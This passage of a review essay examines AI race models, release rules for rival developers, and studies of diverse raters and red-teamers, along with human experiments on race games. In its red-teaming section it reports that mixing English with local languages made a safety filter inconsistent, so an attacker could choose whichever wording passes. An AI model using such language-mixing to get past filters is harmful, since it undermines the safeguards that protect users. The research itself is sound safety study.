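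Laggards matter more if developers can cause a disaster without winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which both states run risky tests, so safety depends on the loser as well as the winner. In the fully decisive example with unknown capabilities, the risk of disaster is 50% if only the winner's precautions count and 75% if both states' precautions count equally. The risk is higher in the second case because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care.

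Laggards can also start a conflict to stop a rival's lead from becoming permanent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games about an AI race in which players whose states were behind often did this. These conflicts undid some very careful safety work by the leaders.

Helping everyone make the technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity at 0.3, neither state deploys its most powerful version straight away if doing so carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. Below about 17%, both do. A safety advance that cuts the chance from 21% to 16% therefore raises the overall risk, because both states then deploy. Further improvements reduce the risk again. Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model.

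### Trade knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, proposes that a leader could also share knowledge with a laggard if the laggard stops racing. In its model, two states make ordinary AI discoveries, each of which is useful and might be the breakthrough that wins the race. Research also causes accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either state cheats, both go back to racing for good.

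The laggard gives up its chance of winning but regularly receives discoveries that the leader has already tested. The leader loses some of its commercial advantage but is certain to win. Both have fewer accidents because only one of them is doing research.

Whether they accept depends on the size of the gap. In the paper's main example, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard has such a good chance of winning that it won't stop. If the leader is three or more ahead, it has so little to fear from a race that it won't keep sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

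Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. If the penalty for losing the race falls from 4 to 1 in the same example, no gap between the states allows a bargain. The laggard would accept one at any gap, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to share. If ordinary discoveries have little value, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race even without a bargain, but if they are very valuable, both states race whatever the gap.

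Sharing knowledge with a laggard can persuade it to stop racing when money would not. A laggard that takes cash and stops research falls further behind each year, until the leader no longer needs to pay. If the laggard foresees this, it may refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can hold even when the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing secret research, for instance when the breakthrough is probably a long way off. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. That arrangement can collapse if the leader has a run of bad luck and runs out of discoveries to share.

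Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. They cite research suggesting that states that receive civilian help are more likely to seek weapons, but that joining the treaty makes them less likely to start a weapons programme. For AI, the developers would need to know which discoveries are safe to share. If the techniques behind a useful product are also most of what a trailing developer needs for the breakthrough, sharing them would help it build what it promised not to build.

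### One reckless developer

Fewer models give developers different goals. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same level of enmity, and Tan leaves to future research the case where a disaster is worse for some developers than for others. But Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and suggest that democracies may mind more than autocracies. They find that a careful state takes fewer precautions when its rival is careless than when its rival is also careful.

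In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two developers can also have different enmities. The table shows the equilibrium when neither developer knows its own capability or the other's, the better performer always wins, and µ is 1.

| Enmity of the two developers | Safety of the first | Safety of the second | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 28% |
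| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Each developer adjusts to the other. The hostile one takes more care than it would against an equally hostile rival, because a more careful rival is easier to beat. The less hostile one takes less care than it would against a rival like itself. The risk is slightly above the midpoint between the risk with two hostile developers and the risk with two less hostile ones, partly because the hostile developer wins 60% of the time.

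The result changes when both developers can see each other's capability, because the precautions the leader can take without losing its lead then depend on the laggard's enmity, not the leader's own. For a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.8 if the laggard's enmity is 0.25, but only 0.2 if it is 1.

The same holds for fear of disaster. Suppose the laggard's enmity is 0.4 and the lead is still 0.2. The leader's safety level is 0.5 if the laggard thinks a disaster is the worst possible result, worth 0, but only 0.25 if the laggard thinks a disaster is half as good as winning. So when capabilities are public, one reckless laggard does make the leader less safe.

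Gan calculates that if one laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for all of them jointly, its rivals slow down only part of the way to that pace, so risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. A cautious developer may instead speed up to finish before a less careful rival. Tan's preliminary work on developers that invest different amounts in safety suggests that this extra motive, the "saviour premium", can arise because one developer really has done more safety research, even if no developer has an inflated opinion of itself.

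### Who has to agree before a release

Developers with the same goals can still disagree about whether a system is safe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such disagreement can be dangerous even if nobody wants to win a race. If several people can each take an action alone, and each takes it only if they believe it will do good, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is badly mistaken.

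Suppose any of five developers can release a dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If all five make the same mistakes, it is 10%, the same as for a single developer. If a majority has to agree before anyone releases the system, and errors are independent, the chance that they wrongly approve it is below 1%.

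| Rule for release | Dangerous system released | Safe system blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may release, independent errors | 41% | 0.001% |
| Majority must agree, independent errors | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must agree, independent errors | 0.001% | 41% |
| Any of these rules, identical errors | 10% | 10% |

Differences in judgement therefore raise the risk of a wrong release if any developer can act alone, and lower it if all developers must agree. Requiring agreement creates the opposite risk, because the most pessimistic developer can block a release that should go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the vetoes of the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

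Developers' errors are probably partly correlated, since they hire from the same universities and use many of the same tests. If the five share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the rest, the chance of a wrong release is about 25% when any one developer can release alone and 5% when a majority must agree. Making developers more alike would reduce the first figure and increase the second.

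A single developer with poor judgement also adds much more risk when any developer can act alone. If one of the five has a 50% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, the chance of a wrong release rises from 41% to 67%, compared with a rise from 0.9% to 2.8% under majority rule.

The fixed 10% is a simplification, because developers are less likely to overlook a large danger than a small one. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each person's estimate equals the action's true value plus a random error, typically about 1 in size. If the true value is −1, a given person wrongly thinks the action is beneficial 16% of the time, and at least one of five people does so 58% of the time. If it is −2, these figures fall to 2% and 11%.

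One remedy that needs no communication is for each developer to ask what it would believe if it knew that every other developer had decided against release, and to release only if it would still go ahead. When harmful and beneficial actions are equally common and their values vary about as much as the errors in estimating them, two people should each act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 0.54. For four people, the threshold rises to 1. This remedy relies on everyone caring about the common good, but a developer in a race has a reason to go ahead anyway, since holding back may let a rival win.

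Bostrom and colleagues find that a majority vote works well, but choosing the voters is difficult. If only developers able to release a system may vote, a developer that stopped building its system because it seemed too dangerous has no vote, so the electorate leans towards optimists. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that everyone the decision affects, including people outside the industry, might have a claim to vote.

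Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own argument. Many advances came from people who ignored the majority, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that in the past independent action may have offset too much deference to authority. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, bases its case against the paper on this objection. The objection is strongest for mistakes that people can notice and undo. A good average record is less reassuring for a release that might be irreversible, because one bad result could outweigh many good ones.

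### Catch one another's mistakes

Independent judgement also helps rivals notice flaws that a developer has overlooked. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of missing a flaw and their errors are independent, all five miss it only once in 100,000 cases. This is the same figure as in the table row where all must agree, and both assume that a warning from any one developer is enough to stop the release.

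For that to happen, the other developers must be able to examine the system before its release. A published summary of safety tests may not be enough, since it leaves out whatever the system's developer didn't think to test. The reviewers' findings must also reach that developer, which must either accept them or answer to someone who can delay the release. Otherwise, even five independent reviews would have no effect on the release, though the public could use them afterwards to see who was right.

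Sharing evidence can work better than counting votes. In the example where the true value is −1, a majority of five developers gets it wrong 3% of the time. If the five pool their estimates and act on the average, they get it wrong 1.3% of the time, because the average reflects how strongly each one doubts or approves. Developers would have to share their results and reasoning, not just a yes-or-no vote. They would also do better to reach their own conclusions before comparing them, because their errors are no longer independent if the first verdict influences the rest.

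Bostrom and colleagues warn that sharing information takes time and resources, that people may still disagree once they have it, and that the information can be dangerous. For example, a developer that tests whether a rival's system can help people make weapons may have to share details that it wants to keep from the public.

Such tests also reveal how capable the system is. According to the results of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this information could lead close rivals to cut precautions if the race is very decisive. An outside examiner could limit the problem by receiving each developer's evidence and reporting only the dangers it finds. But if the examiner's verdict replaces the separate reviews, the developers again rely on one judge.

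## Ask whether varied people make a developer safer

The race models treat each developer as a single decision-maker. Real developers are organisations whose staff, advisers and testers may disagree, so we need other evidence to tell whether a more varied group of people would make one safer. People with different backgrounds might notice hazards that a uniform group would miss, or they might make the organisation less willing to accept known hazards. A company can improve in one of these ways without the other, for example by hiring testers who find twice as many faults but still launching on the planned date.

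### Ten random problem solvers against the ten best

The best-known argument that variety helps a group find solutions comes from economics. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page found that a team picked at random could beat a team of the best individual performers.

Hong and Page's problem solvers are simple procedures that search for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value. Each procedure has three different step sizes between 1 and 20. A procedure with steps of 4, 12 and 13 checks the point 4 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 12, then 13, and so on until none of its steps leads to a higher value. There are 6,840 such procedures. Hong and Page compared a team of the ten that did best alone with a team of ten chosen at random. Within a team, one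 procedure can continue from where another got stuck, and the random team did better.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson repeated the simulation and got the same result. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), lists the members of two of her teams, and the lists suggest why the random one won. The ten best procedures had only 10 different step sizes among them, while the random ten had 19 of the possible 20. A team gets stuck only where none of its steps leads higher. On a ring of random values, that happens at about one point in 11 for a team with 10 step sizes and one in 20 for a team with 19. (These figures are rough, because the best procedures rank highly partly by suiting that particular ring.)

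Thompson nevertheless rejects the slogan "diversity trumps ability". Hong and Page backed it with a theorem, which assumes that

- no problem solver always finds the best answer alone;
- wherever one gets stuck, another can improve on the result;
- one problem solver is better than all the others;
- several copies of a problem solver do no better than one.

She objects that these assumptions practically contain the conclusion. In her example there are six problem solvers, with unlimited copies of each. Fifty picked at random have a 99.9% chance of including all six, and all six together always find the best answer. The best fifty out of 10,000 random picks will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best solver, which sometimes fails. An employer can't hire fifty copies of its best applicant, so she thinks the theorem doesn't apply to recruitment. She also found an error in the published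 theorem, which adding one assumption fixes.

Thompson also objects that diversity may not explain the simulation's result. Hong and Page scored the diversity of two procedures by how much their lists of steps differed, position by position. By that score, Thompson's random team had 131 points and the best team 120, out of a possible 135. But when she built teams with the maximum score, they did worse than the typical random team, so she credits randomness instead. The score is a poor measure of variety, though, because it treats the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different even though they contain the same steps. Her test is evidence against the score, but it doesn't settle whether a wider range of steps helps.

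Page's explanation, in *Making the Difference*, is that people with different tools can achieve more together than their separate abilities suggest. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show whether or when it does.

Even a sound version of the study would support only a narrow claim about staff. According to the University of Michigan's press notice about the study, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, diversity meant differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it, not necessarily differences in race, gender, age or life experience. The two kinds of difference may go together, but the simulation doesn't show that they do.

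The assumptions are also hard for a company looking for hazards to meet. One guarantees that somebody can always get past the point where everyone else is stuck, but the worst hazards may be ones that nobody on the staff can see. Another is that all the procedures rank any two points the same way, but people who test AI systems often disagree about whether something is a hazard at all. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), describes testers who must handle varying definitions of harm with too little guidance.

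### Four hundred engineers and one prediction task

An experiment with AI engineers comes closer to testing the claim. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 people each write a program that predicts how well someone does in maths from the biographical details on a job application. Most were students at a machine-learning bootcamp, and the rest were freelance engineers. Each program made predictions for the same 20,000 people, whose real test scores the researchers knew.

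The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

- one received representative data from which to build the program;
- one received data with realistic gaps;
- one received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased;
- one received the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting such gaps.

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), in the registered plan for *Biased Programmers?*, describe the flawed data as a sample of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. The researchers could also change only an applicant's gender and see whether the prediction changed.

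Flawed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working longer and responding more to rewards when they had it. The simple reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making errors less scattered, but it hardly reduced bias. The technical guide helped those who understood it, but most engineers didn't follow it and wrote worse programs than those who got only the reminder.

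Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. This is weaker evidence about minorities than about women, because only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino. VentureBeat misinterpreted the findings and had to correct the headline and text of its report.

Variety helped in another way. Two men's programs tended to make the same errors, while a man's and a woman's errors were unrelated, so averaging predictions across genders improved them. Suppose each program's errors have a typical size of 10 points. If two men's errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging their predictions cuts the typical error to 8.4. If a man's and a woman's errors have no correlation, averaging cuts it to 7.1. (The correlation of 0.4 is invented.)

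Averaging can't remove an error that everyone makes. If every program marks women down by 5 points because of the flawed data, so does the average of any two, whoever wrote them. A developer that trains all its testers on the same examples of danger might have the same problem.

The engineers in the experiment also worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards. In a real team, members would influence one another's answers. The findings about data, reminders and guides are causal, but the findings about demographics are comparisons between existing groups, because nobody can assign an engineer's gender at random.

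### Different raters flag different images

Developers also rely on raters to judge whether a system's output is harmful. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of roughly equal size, each combining a gender, a generation and one of five ethnicities. The raters scored 1,000 AI-generated images, together with the prompts that produced them, on a five-point scale of harm. Each image received 20 to 30 or more ratings.

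Some groups saw slightly more harm in the images than others. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater. These figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image.

The researchers then simulated a typical safety check, in which five people rate an image and their average rating decides whether it passes. They looked for images that five raters from one group would usually flag and five from outside it would usually pass. Of 450 images chosen for possible bias, Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that raters outside their group passed. Women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men in each category of harm.

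The gap was larger between the varied raters and trained "policy raters", who apply a company's written rules. Policy raters and two automated filters missed many biased images that the varied raters considered harmful. Part of this gap may come from the method. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues took the higher of each rater's two scores, for harm to self and harm to others, which makes the varied raters look more alert. They also chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed. Because the researchers didn't know the policy raters' backgrounds, they can't separate the effect of training from that of experience.

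In their comments, the raters described hazards that the form had no box for. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed 5,372 comments and found objections to distorted faces, images that didn't match the prompt and images that were simply frightening. A picture of a sleeping man covered in red paint troubled many raters because the paint looked like blood. There was no group of similar raters for comparison, so this may show the value of asking an open question more than the value of asking varied people.

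### Testers who know where to look

Unlike raters, who judge what a system has produced, red-teamers have to think of prompts that make it fail. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, where 524 people submitted about 26,000 harmful images. The researchers compared these with about 3,000 from an earlier online challenge whose participants were mostly from North America. Only 83 prompts appeared in both collections.

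Recognizing many of the new failures took local knowledge. The Ewe are a people who live in Ghana, but a request for an Ewe surgeon produced an image of a white man operating on a sheep. Participants in India objected to images of the national flag used as a blanket, which is illegal there. At a Nigerian workshop, some participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye because of cats' association with witchcraft.

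The testers' languages exposed another weakness. The researchers ran a widely used filter on prompts that mixed English with a local language, then on the same prompts translated wholly into English. The filter passed a quarter of the mixed prompts whose English versions it flagged. But it also flagged nearly as many mixed prompts whose English versions it passed, so the total share flagged hardly changed (20.6% for mixed prompts, 20.9% in English). Mixing languages made the filter less consistent but not more lenient overall, although someone trying to get past it could use whichever wording it passed.

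This is good evidence that the two exercises found different things, but the testers' backgrounds weren't the only difference. The local participants attended workshops, worked under supervisors and were encouraged to draw on their own surroundings. There were also five times as many of them, and a large part of the online collection came from one person. To isolate the effect of background, researchers would have to give a uniform group the same training, time and pay.

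People may also suffer from testing a system for harms aimed at them. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 students and graduates of South Korean regional universities, whom many employers regard as inferior, to get a system to express prejudice against people like themselves. The participants used their experience of discrimination to devise effective lines of questioning and felt more empowered, but the work also caused stress and negative thoughts about their own group. In Punjab, where the image study paid for a counsellor, roughly 39% of the students used the service.

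All these studies concern offence, stereotypes and disturbing images. A disaster caused by a competitive race would more likely involve a system that helps someone make a weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. Growing up in Kano or Cape Coast gives a tester no obvious advantage in spotting either, but varied expertise might help. Kim and colleagues cite research in which medical professionals found critical clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. A developer worried about biological weapons has a similar reason to employ biologists, whatever their demographics. More generally, Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) still lists how to adapt red teaming to different languages and cultures as an open question.

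A developer that recruits varied testers may also lose most of the benefit if it combines their judgements by majority vote. Suppose one person in five would recognise a hazard. A randomly chosen panel of five has a 67% chance of including at least one such person, but only a 6% chance of including the at least three needed for a majority. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that majority votes can erase minority views of harm.

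### Would a varied company accept less risk?

A developer that finds more hazards won't necessarily tolerate fewer of them. In the rating study, women and Black raters gave somewhat higher harm scores, which hints that they may tolerate less, but the difference is small. If scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a 0.55 probability that a random woman scores higher than a random man would put the average woman about 0.18 standard deviations above the average man. Replacing half of an all-male panel with women would then raise its average by 0.09 standard deviations, far less than the usual difference between two individuals.

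Demographics may also be the wrong thing to select for. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites research in which people's moral values, or their individual habits as raters, predicted their safety judgements better than demographics did. A company that wanted more caution could recruit cautious people directly.

Raters also lose nothing by calling an image harmful, whereas a manager who delays a launch may lose a bonus, a customer or the race. None of the studies above asked participants to decide on a launch, so they can't establish that varied staff cause a developer to take less risk. A causal test would have to change who sits on release committees for reasons unrelated to the company's attitude to risk, then track what the committees approve. Comparing varied companies with uniform ones wouldn't be enough, because cautious companies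 may be more likely to recruit varied staff.

A group can be varied without being cautious. For example, the members of a uniform committee of five might accept a disaster risk of up to 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6%, while the members of a varied committee of five might accept up to 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The table shows the highest risk at which each committee would launch.

| Who must approve the launch | Uniform committee | Varied committee |
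|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4% | 1% |
| A majority | 5% | 5% |
| Any one member | 6% | 20% |

Variety among its people makes a developer more cautious if everyone has a veto and less cautious if anyone can go ahead alone, as with separate developers. Under majority rule, variety makes no difference here. If the chief executive decides after hearing everyone, the committee matters only as far as it changes the chief executive's mind.

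### Broader participation in AI safety

Some researchers want to widen the field of AI safety, not just a company's staff. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to treating the field as mainly about existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They argue that this framing puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt such a catastrophe will happen resist safety measures in general.

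Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh base their argument on a review of 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed. The largest group deals with systems that fail on noisy or unusual data, and others cover deliberate attacks, poor monitoring and unsafe trial and error by learning systems. Only a few discuss existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety continues the kind of engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer, and that a broader group of participants would bring more funding and more practical solutions.

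The review shows that people do many kinds of work under the heading of safety. The range is wide partly because the search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so the search was bound to find papers about noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the search ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. A count of papers also can't show whether broader participation makes any AI system less dangerous.

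Someone who thinks catastrophe is by far the largest danger might object that a broader field would spend its limited time and money on smaller problems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh anticipate this objection, saying that they don't want to diminish research on existential risk and that newcomers could bring fresh perspectives to it. The disagreement is partly about resources. If a broader field attracts new money, both kinds of work can grow, but with a fixed budget, more money for one means less for the other.

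Fairness is also a reason to involve affected people in testing, even if their participation doesn't uncover more hazards or change the chance of a race disaster. Whoever tests a system helps decide which harms count, so the people exposed to those harms have a claim to be involved. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points out that harms to migrants or young people may go unexamined if test prompts leave out their experiences.

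### When the finding can't delay the release

Better detection makes a release safer only if the developer acts on what its testers find. An invented example shows how a race can keep it from doing so. Half of all new systems contain a serious flaw, and a flawed system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster after release. Uniform testers find the flaw half the time, and varied testers find it 90% of the time. The winner of the race gets 100, or nothing if its own system causes a disaster.

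A developer that releases on schedule has a 70% chance of winning. If it knowingly releases the flawed system, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.8 × 100, or 56. Fixing the flaw removes the danger but delays the release. If the delay cuts its chance of winning to 60%, fixing the flaw has an expected payoff of 60, so the developer fixes it. If the delay cuts that chance to 40%, fixing the flaw has an expected payoff of only 40, so the developer releases the flawed system.

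| Chance of winning after a delay | What the developer does about a known flaw | Disaster risk with uniform testers | Disaster risk with varied testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Fixes it | 5% | 1% |
| 40% | Releases anyway | 10% | 10% |

With a mild penalty for delay, varied testers cut the risk by four-fifths. With a severe one, they make no difference, although they are just as good at their jobs. (The table leaves out the danger from a rival's system.)

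This problem doesn't arise for flaws that take no time to fix, and many of the failures that varied testers find may be like that. For example, a company can often improve a filter for mixed languages without postponing a launch. The race has the most effect on flaws that are slow to fix and unlikely to cause a disaster. In the example above, the developer would give up to 14 percentage points of its chance of winning to fix a flaw with a 20% chance of causing a disaster. It would give up only 0.7 points to fix a flaw with a 1% chance, even if the disaster would kill thousands of people outside the company.

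Making the developer pay for a disaster would give it more reason to fix a flaw. When a delay cuts its chance of winning to 40%, the developer would fix the 20% flaw if a disaster would cost it more than 80. It would fix the 1% flaw only if the cost exceeded 2,930, about 29 times the prize. Few companies could pay that much, so someone other than the developer would need the power to stop the release.

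## Check the models against people and AI agents

The network simulations assume that developers copy whichever neighbour earns more, and most of the equilibrium models assume that each developer works out its best reply to the others. Researchers can't test these assumptions by rerunning the AI industry with different developers, but they can put people or AI agents in the simulated developers' position and observe what they do.

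### People on unequal networks

The hub effect depends on small players copying rich ones. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) tested whether unequal connections help real people cooperate. About 1,200 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma at the same time. Roughly half played on a 25-by-25 lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, and the rest on a network where some players had many more neighbours than others.

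Unlike the simulated players, people did not cooperate more on the uneven network. According to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), a reanalysis of the data, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both networks.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues think the reason is that players responded to their neighbours' choices and ignored their neighbours' earnings. People were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round. In the AI simulations, hubs got most of their influence from their wealth, which players like these would ignore. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), simulated players followed rules that an earlier experiment had found in people. Some were "moody": their response to their neighbours depended on their own last choice. With these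 rules, the shape of the network neither helped nor hurt cooperation.

These results cast doubt on the copying rule, and therefore on the claim that unequal connections make a race safer. But they don't settle the question for companies. The game had no finishing line and no disaster, and a company has more reason than a volunteer to watch what its rivals earn, since its investors will ask why a competitor is growing faster.

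### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied the race without the network. They recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to act for a company competing for "technological supremacy".

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Two Safe players earn 1 each for the round, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, worth £2. If the players tie, they split it.

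Playing Unsafe also raises the risk of a setback, which wipes out everything the player earned in the race. A winner who chose Unsafe in every round faces the maximum risk, and one who chose it half the time faces half that. The loser faces no risk. The researchers set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows a player's expected earnings if both players stick to one action for a race of average length.

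| Player and rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 6.8 |

At 10%, there is no dilemma because Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players get slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, a player who has to pick one action for the whole race does best by matching the rival, so the game is a stag hunt.

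Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. People would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and their attitudes to risk would predict how often they played Unsafe. Both predictions failed. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. The researchers had measured attitudes to risk beforehand by asking everyone to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 to a coin flip between 2 and 70, and the choice of gamble didn't predict Unsafe play.

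The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their model had predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two groups. Even so, a ninefold increase in the maximum risk reduced Unsafe play by only about eight percentage points.

### What Unsafe play followed

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Their main regressions use 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round on. Each coefficient is a change in the log-odds of playing Unsafe.

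The clearest pattern is that people were more likely to play Unsafe after their rival did. In the simplest regression that includes the previous round, the coefficient is 0.86, which multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by 2.4. A player with a 45% chance of playing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a 66% chance after an Unsafe one. In the most detailed regression, the coefficient is 0.61 for a player who has just played Safe.

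People who opened with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later, with a coefficient of 0.29. In the most detailed regression, the coefficient drops to 0.22 and is no longer statistically significant at conventional levels.

The main pattern is weaker in the preregistered regression, which accounts for some pairs playing Unsafe more often than others throughout. The coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.28, just short of significance. Players didn't choose their rivals, so two players who behave alike have probably influenced each other at some point. But that influence may be less direct from one round to the next than the other regressions suggest.

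The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. In the simpler regressions, players who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe. The opposite pattern appears only when the regression lets the effect of position depend on both players' choices in the previous round. The next table shows the summed coefficients for each case.

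| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both played Unsafe | +23% |

So being behind is associated with more Unsafe play mainly when both players have just played Safe. The estimate for that case is barely significant (p = 0.048) and isn't significant if the regression leaves out first moves.

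In this game, a player is behind only if the rival has played Unsafe more often, because each Unsafe choice gains exactly half a step over a Safe one. A player who responds with Unsafe may therefore be retaliating rather than trying to catch up. Giving a randomly chosen player a head start would separate being behind from facing a more reckless rival.

The rules also reward recklessness in a player who is losing. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who is certain to lose earns more by playing Unsafe and risks nothing. In an actual race, a trailing developer's system could fail too.

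Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the race is short and artificial, that the risk falls only on the player who takes it, and that they never varied the competition. They also warn against reading the coefficients as the causal effect of one round on the next, because each choice depends on everything that came before it.

### Four strategies

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model that adds a fourth strategy to the three in the 2020 baseline (always Safe, always Unsafe and conditionally safe). The new strategy, which they call conditionally antisocial safe, starts Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

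Pham and colleagues reconstructed the model and calculated how much Unsafe play it predicts when a strategy's success strongly affects whether players copy it. They later had language models play the same race for *Humans Are More Diverse*.

| Maximum risk | Most common strategy | Unsafe play predicted | Unsafe play by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | Start Unsafe, then copy | 98% | 56% |
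| 90% | Start Safe, then copy | 2% | 56% |

Always Safe never wins, because a single Unsafe move can beat it. A player who opens with Unsafe and then copies an always-Safe rival finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that one move carries a risk of less than 7%, so the player can expect to earn about 103, compared with 59 for staying Safe. At a maximum risk of 90%, the player can still expect about 99.

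When an always-Unsafe winner has a 90% chance of losing everything, the loser can expect to earn more than the winner. Suppose a player starts Safe against an always-Unsafe rival and then copies the rival's moves. After nine rounds, the player is half a step behind and keeps 16.6 in round payments. The rival wins the prize, but the risk reduces its expected payoff to 11.8. This is why starting Safe does best in the model, and the result depends on the rule that losers face no risk.

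The model predicts that Unsafe play collapses between 60% and 90% risk, but people showed no sign of this. To match people's behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make copying much more random. Their best fit has a β of 0.01, which means a player copies someone earning 50 more only 62% of the time. In the same fit, 5% of strategy changes are random experiments. The fitted model reproduces the drop in Unsafe play from the low-risk group to the other two. But almost any model would come closer to people's middling rates if its players chose nearly at random, so the fit is weak evidence that people use these four strategies.

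### What the race suggests about diversity

The experiment did not test the effect of diversity. Every player had the same speed, payoffs and information, and the researchers did not compare varied pairs with uniform ones. But the players themselves varied. Half were women, they came from dozens of countries, and their choices of gamble ranged from the safest to the riskiest.

The supplement to the paper lists the coefficients for sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk, and none is significant. The experiment can't rule out modest differences. In the most detailed regression, for example, men's odds of playing Unsafe could be anywhere from about 16% lower to 31% higher than women's. But if varied attitudes to risk had a large effect on how people race, it should probably have shown up here.

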